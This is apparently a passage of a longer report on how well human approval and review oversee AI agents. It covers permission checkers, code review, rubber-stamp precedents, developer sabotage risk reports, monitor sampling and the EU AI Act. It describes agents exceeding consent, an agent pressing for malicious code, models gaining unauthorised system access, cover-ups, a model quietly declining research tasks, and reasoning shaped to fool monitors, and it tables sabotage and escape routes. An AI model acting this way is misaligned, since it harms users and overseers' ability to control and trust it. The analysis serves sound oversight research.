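Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated checker. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic counted harm as serious if the grading model scored it 7 or more out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity tested.

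Users chose their own settings, so they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Those who kept manual approval may have caused more serious harm because their work was riskier, even if they reviewed each command more carefully.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. The table shows how this could reverse the result if monitoring flagged sessions with the checker three times as often as those without it. The first two rows are invented.

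| | Manual approval | Automated checker |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with such harm | about 6 | about 7 |

The checker would have the worse record per session if the monitoring flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often. Agents work for longer stretches when nobody has to answer prompts, so each session may contain more to flag. But agents also get more done in longer sessions, so a comparison per completed task might favour the checker again.

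The model that graded the sessions could also have misclassified some actions as ones the user had requested. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version of the checker had allowed, it found that the checker had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have left such actions out of the 2.4 per cent. Anthropic's figures don't show whether this happened.

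In the "manually approved" sessions, a person did not necessarily read every command. Nearly half of command-line users had standing rules, so some of the harm in those sessions may have come from commands that nobody saw. The comparison is therefore modest evidence that the checker is safer than manual approval as people normally use it, but little evidence of how it compares with a person who reads each prompt. Anthropic wrote in its spring account that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the checker is arguably a step backwards.

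The checker does have one advantage that a firm could copy. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool output from what the checker sees, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The checker judges the user's instructions and the agent's commands. When Anthropic put the removed material back, the checker did worse on a set of real dangerous actions.

### How developers decide what to check

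When software approves individual commands, people tend to review finished work instead. Anthropic reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, leave research agents running overnight and have code changes ready to review by morning.

To find out how developers handle such reviews, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked and relied on checking the result. They described four shortcuts:

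- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They accepted code that passed its tests.
- They skimmed the changes, or the agent's explanation of them, for anything that looked out of place.
- They trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know.

The change to the invoice page could get past all four. The plan didn't mention the access check, all 212 tests passed, and the summary contained nothing odd. The engineer might notice the deletion by skimming the changed lines, but only if she knew that code well enough to see why the check was there.

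Developers varied their review effort with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on his understanding of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided the developer judges the stakes correctly. A request to speed up a web page sounds routine, so the engineer might give it the lighter review.

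The interviews also show that each refusal creates more work for the reviewer, who might therefore hesitate to refuse. When developers ask an agent to fix one problem, it may change other parts of the code too, so they feel they have to review everything again. They also read the code more slowly than if they had written it themselves. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

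Some developers looked for a second opinion. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since nobody can examine everything an agent does. The study relies on the developers' own accounts of their habits, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks produce more to read, which would probably make the shortcuts more tempting.

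### Code review under volume

The problem grows with the amount of code. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, and human code review had become a bottleneck.

Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they do determine how much a reviewer has to read. If the same people still reviewed everything at the same pace, an engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would now need eight. The firm would have to hire more reviewers, accept delays, use software for part of the review, or let people read less carefully.

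By March 2026, many proposed code changes were already getting "skims rather than deep reads" from human reviewers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic responded with a team of AI agents that look for bugs in each change and leave comments for the human reviewer, whose approval is still required. The share of changes with substantive review comments then rose from 16 to 54 per cent.

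The increase doesn't show that people read more closely, because the AI reviewer writes comments too. A change without comments may have had a thorough review that found nothing wrong. Engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, but this is as ambiguous as a 97 per cent approval rate, because the findings may be excellent or engineers may accept them without checking.

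A single case is more persuasive. An engineer proposed a one-line change to a live service, the kind that normally gets quick approval. The AI reviewer warned that it would break the service's authentication, the step that establishes who a user is. The engineer fixed the change and later said they wouldn't have found the problem alone. The fault in the invoice page is similar, because one small edit removes a protection.

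Anthropic also ran the AI reviewer on older changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the AI reviewer would have added protection, although about two thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic attributes the bugs to its engineers. The result may not apply to code that Claude writes, because a Claude reviewer could miss the same kinds of mistakes that Claude makes when writing code.

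### Signatures in bulk

Before AI agents, some organisations already had people sign more decisions than they could examine. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A Cigna algorithm checked whether the company accepted the claimed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

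The doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' medical records, which held the independent evidence. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Internal documents showed that doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims unexamined was incorrect. It also said that reviews happened after treatment, so that nobody went without care. Former executives told the reporters that the system saved money by denying claims the company had previously paid and by sparing doctors the work of reviewing them.

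One patient, himself a doctor, contested Cigna's denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test had just found one. An outside doctor then read the medical record and concluded, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Access to the record or independence from Cigna could explain why this doctor corrected the error.

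Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so its doctors would seldom have learned of their mistakes. ProPublica reported that about 80 per cent of appealed denials in a separate Cigna programme were overturned. That figure can't be used as an error rate for the bulk denials, because it comes from a different process and patients probably appeal the denials they think are wrong.

American mortgage companies had a similar practice, which became known as *robo-signing* in 2010. In many states, a company that wanted to repossess a home had to give the court a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 such documents a month without checking most of their contents. Even if he did nothing else at work, he had about a minute for each. He saw statements that others had prepared, and the evidence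 that could have contradicted them was in the loan files.

In 2011 federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files. Most of the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, but a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy. The signature had added almost no protection, yet most of the signed decisions would have looked justified to someone who checked only whether the borrower owed money. A firm whose agent is usually right could likewise go for years without discovering that its approvals add almost no protection. In 2012 five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion over robo-signing and other abuses.

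Both cases are relevant to AI agents because people used signatures to meet a legal requirement for individual review. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with the state's law. However, neither case involved an AI agent, and the signers, whose employers had designed the job around speed, had little in common with an engineer who wants her software to work.

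### The Arup payment

A careful person can also approve something harmful if all the evidence they see is false. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a request for a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud.

The employee then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was an AI-generated imitation. The call overcame the employee's doubts, and the employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million). The fraud was discovered when the employee contacted head office, about a week after the first message.

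Unlike Cigna's doctors, this employee had time to think and had noticed the warning signs. The same criminals controlled both the message and the video call that seemed to confirm it. A call to head office on a known number would have provided independent evidence, as the employee eventually discovered. A firm can require such a call for every large payment, so that the check doesn't depend on an employee feeling suspicious.

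This fraud is relevant to approval screens that show a summary, a test report and a second agent's endorsement. If one agent could have influenced all three, the reviewer may in effect have only one source. Because people planned the fraud and used AI to produce the evidence, it can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive their reviewers.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, at least one American missile struck an elementary school in the city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited a New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the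 US government had not formally released its findings or directly accepted blame. The findings were still unpublished in late November. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, had to use the available evidence to assess whether the strike was lawful.

AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed. The US military planned strikes with Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly included Anthropic's Claude. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

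Evidence that the building was a school existed well before the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not share information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and information about the school was publicly available.

Accounts differ on what the people who approved the strike could have known. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. But three sources told CNN that the targeting software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

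If Semafor's account is right, the main problem was missing evidence, and a more attentive reviewer with the same file might still have approved the strike. CNN's sources, if they are right, describe someone who had a reason to stop and chose not to. Both accounts could be true of different people at different stages. The remedies differ. Better links between databases would not help people who disregard warnings, whereas a rule that blocks a strike until someone has updated the intelligence would not depend on their attention.

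The time anyone spent on this target is not public. Semafor reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and The Decoder reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Because many people worked in parallel, the review time for the school can't be calculated from these figures. But they suggest there may have been little time to look for evidence beyond what the system supplied.

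### Refusals that worked

All four cases became known because something went wrong. When a reviewer correctly refuses a request, the only record is usually a line in a log, so public cases will include far more failures than successes even if reviewers stop most harmful requests. The cases can show how approval fails, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of harmful requests reviewers stop.

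In the clearest documented success, a software maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026. The maintainer could examine the code the project would have run, rather than rely on the agent's description of it. The agent pressed for acceptance, but a volunteer project has no deadline that depends on a stranger's contribution. Refusing was also easy, since the code could not enter the project without the maintainer's consent. Cigna's doctors also had the power to refuse, but none of the maintainer's other advantages.

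Employees at Anthropic have also stopped their own agents. To test its automated checker, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. Some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, and others from sessions flagged afterwards. The checker missed about nine of the 52 (17 per cent), mostly because it misjudged what the user had authorised, which the user is in a better position to know.

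The same collection suggests a way to estimate a catch rate from ordinary work. If employees had refused 20 of the 52 actions at a prompt and approved the other 32, their catch rate on the known cases would be 38 per cent. Anthropic gives only the total, and some of the flagged actions may never have produced a prompt. The true rate would be lower if other harmful approvals had gone unnoticed. A firm could estimate how many harmful approvals it had missed by checking a random sample of approved requests.

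## How AI developers credit human review in their risk assessments

AI developers have more records of agents' work than almost any other firms, and some publish assessments of how dangerous their own models are. In these assessments, developers count human review among the safeguards that keep the risk low. People at the company also review and approve the finished assessment, which is based partly on evidence that AI models collected.

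Anthropic has published several unusually detailed risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act against its intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published further reports in February, April and August 2026.

### Human review in the February 2026 report

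Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers *sabotage*, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation and makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying safety research. Anthropic takes human review into account even when describing the threat. It considers sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex work and people are heavily involved in reviewing what they produce, but considers serious harm highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

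At the time, a person had to review all code before it joined Anthropic's shared codebases. A Claude model also reviewed the code but could not block it. The other safeguards were staff reports of odd behaviour, automated monitoring of some coding sessions, software that blocked certain risky actions, and security controls around the model itself. Anthropic did not think any one of these safeguards gave very strong assurance alone, but it was reasonably confident that together they would detect a model that attempted many actions strongly suggestive of sabotage.

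The report sets out eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe and rates the reasons to think each is unlikely.

| Route to catastrophe | Harmful actions needed | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing safety research badly | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging particular safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
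| Hiding flaws in code for future models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting future models' training data | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Escaping and operating independently | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unauthorised inside Anthropic | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
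| Distorting decisions in governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Anthropic never rates its safeguards as strong, and never rates them above its evidence that the model wouldn't try to misbehave. Its case for low risk therefore depends more on its beliefs about the model than on anyone catching misbehavior. The last column covers automated monitoring as well as human review, so human reviewers get only part of the credit there.

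For the first route, Anthropic rated human involvement separately, as "weak". Claude did not commonly carry out any critical part of Anthropic's safety research without frequent human participation and review. Anthropic therefore thought selective underperformance was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. It expected even this protection to fade as research agents improved. It had also made only modest efforts to find out how reliably staff reported bad behaviour, and was not confident that every important kind of problem would reach the people writing the assessment.

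These cautious ratings are consistent with the experiments in which people missed most dangerous commands and hidden defects. But because "weak" and "moderate" are not catch rates, a reader can't use them to calculate expected loss or how much the risk would rise if the code reviewers began to skim.

Code review matters most for the third route, hidden flaws in code, where one approved change could be enough. The engineer who approves the deleted access check has the same kind of task, except that her agent isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic also credits standard security defences against such flaws, so it does not rely on code review alone.

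People may now do a smaller share of code review. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the code review described in Anthropic's August report runs on a Claude model, and infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal reviews. Anthropic still required human approval in March, but by June it was calling human review a bottleneck. If Mowshowitz is right, an AI model has largely taken over a safeguard that people provided in February, and evidence about how well people reviewed code would no longer support the credit given to code review.

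### Repeated misconduct and the chance of noticing it

Anthropic's confidence is based on the same reasoning as the spot-check formula, that a model that has to misbehave many times gives its overseers many chances to notice. In February it added that a few unambiguous detections could lead it to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. A model attempting sabotage would therefore have to avoid obvious slips in every session, and Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was unlikely to manage that.

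The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August depends on four claims. A model that caused harm would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and Anthropic would then probably prevent the catastrophe. If each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there is a 66 per cent chance that all four are true. At 80 per cent each, the chance falls to 41 per cent.

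People matter most after an action is flagged, because they decide whether it is a real attempt at dangerous misbehaviour and what to do about it. Mowshowitz doubts that they would recognise such an attempt, because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour and he is not convinced that the dangerous kind would look different. Anthropic has made a similar judgement before, when it decided that the cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did not imply a significantly higher risk of catastrophe.

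The chain applies only to harm that Anthropic could still reverse. The company argues separately that it would probably contain irreversible threats too. Mowshowitz finds that argument unconvincing, especially for a model that copies itself to computers outside the company. Approval before the model acts would help more in such a case, provided the reviewer could recognise what she was approving.

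The August report also leaves deliberately poor work out of the chain, because each instance looks like an ordinary mistake. One incident suggests that human review can be slow to catch such work. As part of a controlled safety experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude was willing to improve known methods but not to invent new ones, and the researchers discovered this only three days later, when they read the experiment's notebook.

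Human review caught the problem, and a three-day delay to one experiment is tolerable. The consequences would be much harder to accept if the agent had been doing the same thing across hundreds of experiments that nobody reviewed.

### What 50 transcripts a week can reveal

Anthropic can't have people read everything its agents do. By August, Claude models were screening much of its staff's use of AI, and other software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. Researchers then read about 50 records of agents' work a week, nearly all of them selected because an AI model had flagged them as worrying.

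Having staff read only the transcripts that a model flags is a sensible way to find the worst cases quickly, but it doesn't show how many cases the model misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts show real misconduct, and a model flags 10 of these along with 40 harmless ones. Staff who read all 50 flagged transcripts find 10 cases and may think the system works well. The other 10 cases are among the 950 transcripts that nobody reads, so reading the flagged ones more carefully wouldn't find them.

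A random sample of the unflagged transcripts could. If staff read *n* of them and find no misconduct, the true share could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If five of the 50 weekly transcripts were a random draw from the unflagged ones, a year without a finding would put the limit at about one in 87. If all 50 were, it would be about one in 870. The random share is therefore the most informative part of the reading for anyone who wants to know how far to trust the models' selection, even though it will usually turn up nothing.

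Reading transcripts at random is much less useful for finding very rare events. A rate of one in 870 would still allow more than 1,000 cases of misconduct in a million transcripts. To learn whether a model detects something that happens once in a million sessions, a developer has to plant realistic examples and count how many the model flags.

In April, Anthropic checked whether any of the tasks used to train Mythos Preview might reward a model for seeking power. An automated evaluation scored the tasks, and staff read the highest-scoring ones and found nothing concerning. This result is reassuring if the scores are roughly right. But Anthropic had not measured how well its main check on training tasks worked, and knew that the check had missed some faulty ones.

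### 133 million exchanges and 92 transcripts

The largest case in which a model selected what people read concerns biological weapons. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping to make such weapons did not run on its conversations with outside contractors who rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

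After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Many came from *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers.

| Transcripts | Number | Read by staff, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, from Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Flagged, from red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
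| Flagged, all others | 62 | 62 |
| Not flagged | The rest of the 133 million exchanges | None |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful research. Anthropic concluded the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

If none of the 30 randomly selected transcripts showed misuse, probably no more than about 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts did. No similar calculation is possible for the unflagged conversations, so Anthropic's conclusion about them depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises misuse.

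Sonnet 5 does not have to be very good at detecting harmful conversations for the search to rule out widespread misuse. If there had been ten such conversations, and the model had an independent 50 per cent chance of flagging each, it would have missed all ten only about once in 1,000 searches. If there had been only two, it would have missed both one time in four. It could also miss any number of conversations of a kind it doesn't classify as harmful. So the search is good evidence against common misuse but weaker evidence against a single serious case, which matters more for biological weapons.

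The gap had also affected an earlier approval. Anthropic published its February report while the filters were still off, and the report did not cover the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so whoever approved it could have read it closely without learning of the problem. Anthropic has since revised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and says the discovery makes similar undiscovered problems more likely.

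Incomplete records also affected a search for security incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. It had found them after an AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of relevant transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Staff identified the missing set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

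Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. The second search is far more reassuring than the first, but it happened because preparing evidence for an outsider led staff to ask whether the collection was complete. A reviewer who received only the first search's results would have had no particular reason to ask.

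### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. In April, it had described the risk as very low but higher than for previous models.

The people who approved the August rating chose "low", although Anthropic says that its arguments probably still support "very low". The choice was contested inside the company, with senior staff on both sides. Human judgement was useful here because the people deciding took account of events that the formal argument did not handle well.

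It also shows that the evidence only loosely determines the rating. A different group of managers could have approved "very low" based on the same document. Mowshowitz points out that the terms have no strict definitions, and he would be inclined to call the risk "medium". Nobody can test a rating without a number, so nobody can show that the people who approve these ratings are good at it.

The higher rating had limited practical effect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it had no plans to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best released one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes more specific changes in response to the incidents, with wider monitoring and a pause on some high-risk training tasks until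 staff had reviewed them manually. Unlike a rating in a published report, this review can prevent a paused task from resuming.

### Claude's review of the draft

Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft section on misalignment in its risk assessment. The company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily concealed anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports.

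Claude began by noting its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A method for keeping certain material out of training data, on which the argument relied, had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
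- Anthropic had completely removed an incident from the public version that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published a less specific account.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have deserved a more detailed response if there had been more time, but it did not delay the report.

By the auditors' standard, a reviewer with so little objectivity shouldn't count, however competent it is, so Claude's description of the section as largely faithful adds almost nothing to the case for low risk. Claude's criticisms deserve more weight because Anthropic's staff can check them without relying on Claude's objectivity. For example, they can look up whether the exclusion method failed.

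Claude also had an advantage over most human reviewers because it could search the company's internal records instead of relying on the draft, and could do so quickly enough to review every draft. The 24 minutes are weak evidence about how thorough it was, since a model reads much faster than a person, and they don't show which records it examined.

Claude's review was only advisory, because Claude could not delay publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of these reports but had not done so for the August report.

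### METR's outside reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the 2025 pilot, with varying access. For a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and other unpublished material. It also drew on outside research and its own tests, including its estimate of the length of software tasks the model can complete. Those tests provided independent evidence, which a longer report from Anthropic would not have done.

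METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI could speed up technical progress beyond what society can cope with. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the section does not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

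Anthropic's evidence on this subject came mainly from a survey of 16 staff, because Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on the company's automated tests for the results to be useful. None of the staff thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. Evidence from people can also be poor, since even those who use an agent every day can disagree widely about how much it helps them.

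METR published two reviews of the August report. In one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. They could check whether the argument was coherent, but had no separate records to compare it with. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering their conclusions.

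METR had much more information for the other review, including extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic held that its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

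This disagreement is substantial because a developer uses such a threshold to decide when it needs stronger protections. A wrong judgement could delay those protections even if the present risk is low. The disagreement also shows that an outside reviewer with good access can agree with a developer's overall conclusion and still reject one of its important claims, and a simple "approved" would have hidden that rejection.

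If a developer can veto a review without anyone finding out, the published reviews may be the more favourable ones. Anthropic kept the right to redact unpublished information from the November review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the findings. Because METR could disclose this, readers can learn something if it doesn't, as the buyer of apples in Grossman's example could from a missing label.

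None of these reviews works as prior approval. METR's November review appeared almost four months after the date it covers, and by then Anthropic had newer models in use. The review can improve the next assessment, but Anthropic had already made its decisions about the July models. METR has also tested newer models for Anthropic, which reports that the results for Claude Fable 5.1 were consistent with its own rating of low risk from automated research.

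### Who approves a model

Anthropic also reviews a model before its own staff can use it widely, since a model can cause harm inside the company long before any public release. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Most or all of the test results come from earlier versions of the model, because the newest version has only just finished training. Anthropic began with limited use of its most capable internal model in places with better controls, which reduced the damage a mistaken approval could do.

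Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to prepare a *safety case* when a model reaches a level of capability that could cause severe harm. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must find it adequate before the model's general release. The framework extends such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

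Each of the three companies produces most of the evidence about the model it wants to use and employs the people who approve it. More and more of that evidence comes from automated tests and AI graders, such as the monitor that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks. The senior people who sign off are unlikely to read many of the transcripts. They depend on reports from staff, who depend on what the graders flagged.

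Human review can still end in refusal, as it did with OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had tested honesty and obedience separately from task success, which gave the people deciding a specific reason to refuse.

### Human review as one layer among several

Developers can reasonably reply that no single safeguard has to work well, because several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one if they tend to miss different actions. Anthropic rated the contribution of human participation as weak, and it never claimed that its code reviewers would stop a determined saboteur.

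However, Anthropic's layers have several things in common, including their reliance on Claude models to monitor other Claude models and to choose most of what researchers read. Anthropic tested whether its models favour their own work when they grade it, and found effectively no such bias in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 and a modest one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But even an impartial grader can miss the same errors as the model it grades.

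The automated monitors also rely heavily on models' written reasoning. In February Anthropic said it had not directly trained Claude Opus 4.6 to look good to its monitors or code reviewers. It later found that the model's written reasoning had accidentally influenced rewards in an estimated 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. Such training could teach a model to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving better, which could mislead both the monitor and a person reading the same reasoning.

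The most important assumption the layers share is that current models are unlikely to be able to hide misconduct from their overseers. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Its tests of models' ability to conceal their reasoning and actions give the assumption some support, and Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now. If it is wrong, several layers fail together, including human review wherever people depend on what the monitors flag. The layers therefore offer much less protection against a model that is good at concealment than against one that is not.

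In April, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

A developer could measure what human review adds by counting the problems that people catch after every other safeguard has missed them. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, testers refused 143 dangerous commands, including 6 that the automated checker missed. The risk credit for adding people to the checker should be based on those 6. For code review, a developer could plant realistic flaws, let the AI reviewer go first, and count how many of the remaining flaws people find.

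The incidents of 2026 suggest that people may add more to oversight when they look where the automated system did not direct them. Researchers discovered Claude's partial refusals by reading a notebook, and staff found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. An outside tip revealed that a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. These cases are too few to give a rate, and nobody can count the undiscovered problems. They still give developers a reason to reserve some reviewer time for records that no model has selected.

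## How laws and regulators credit human review

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much credit to give human review in their risk assessments. Other organisations that use AI face laws and official guidance, nearly all of which mention human review. A rule can require that a person be present and have the chance to refuse, which a "Reject" button on the engineer's screen would satisfy. It can require that the person have the information, training and authority needed to judge. It can also require the organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors, which would take something like a measured catch rate.

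### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. A coding agent that speeds up an invoice page would normally fall outside this rule. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
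- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists five abilities that human overseers should have. It is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name, but on that point it only requires providers to help people stay aware of the bias, and awareness doesn't prevent it. Warnings did not stop faulty machines from influencing people in Skitka's and the Joint Research Centre's experiments.

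Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which could support a stricter reading. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would look for a stop button and a training course, while an experimenter would give reviewers wrong outputs and count how many they caught. The choice between these methods will largely determine whether compliance with Article 14 is evidence about risk.

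Article 14 has no rule about who produces the evidence, so a system could write the explanation its overseer uses to interpret it. The Act does require high-risk systems to log events automatically, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in a report on managing the risks of AI agents. These logs could provide independent evidence if the system can't alter them, but Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to look at them.

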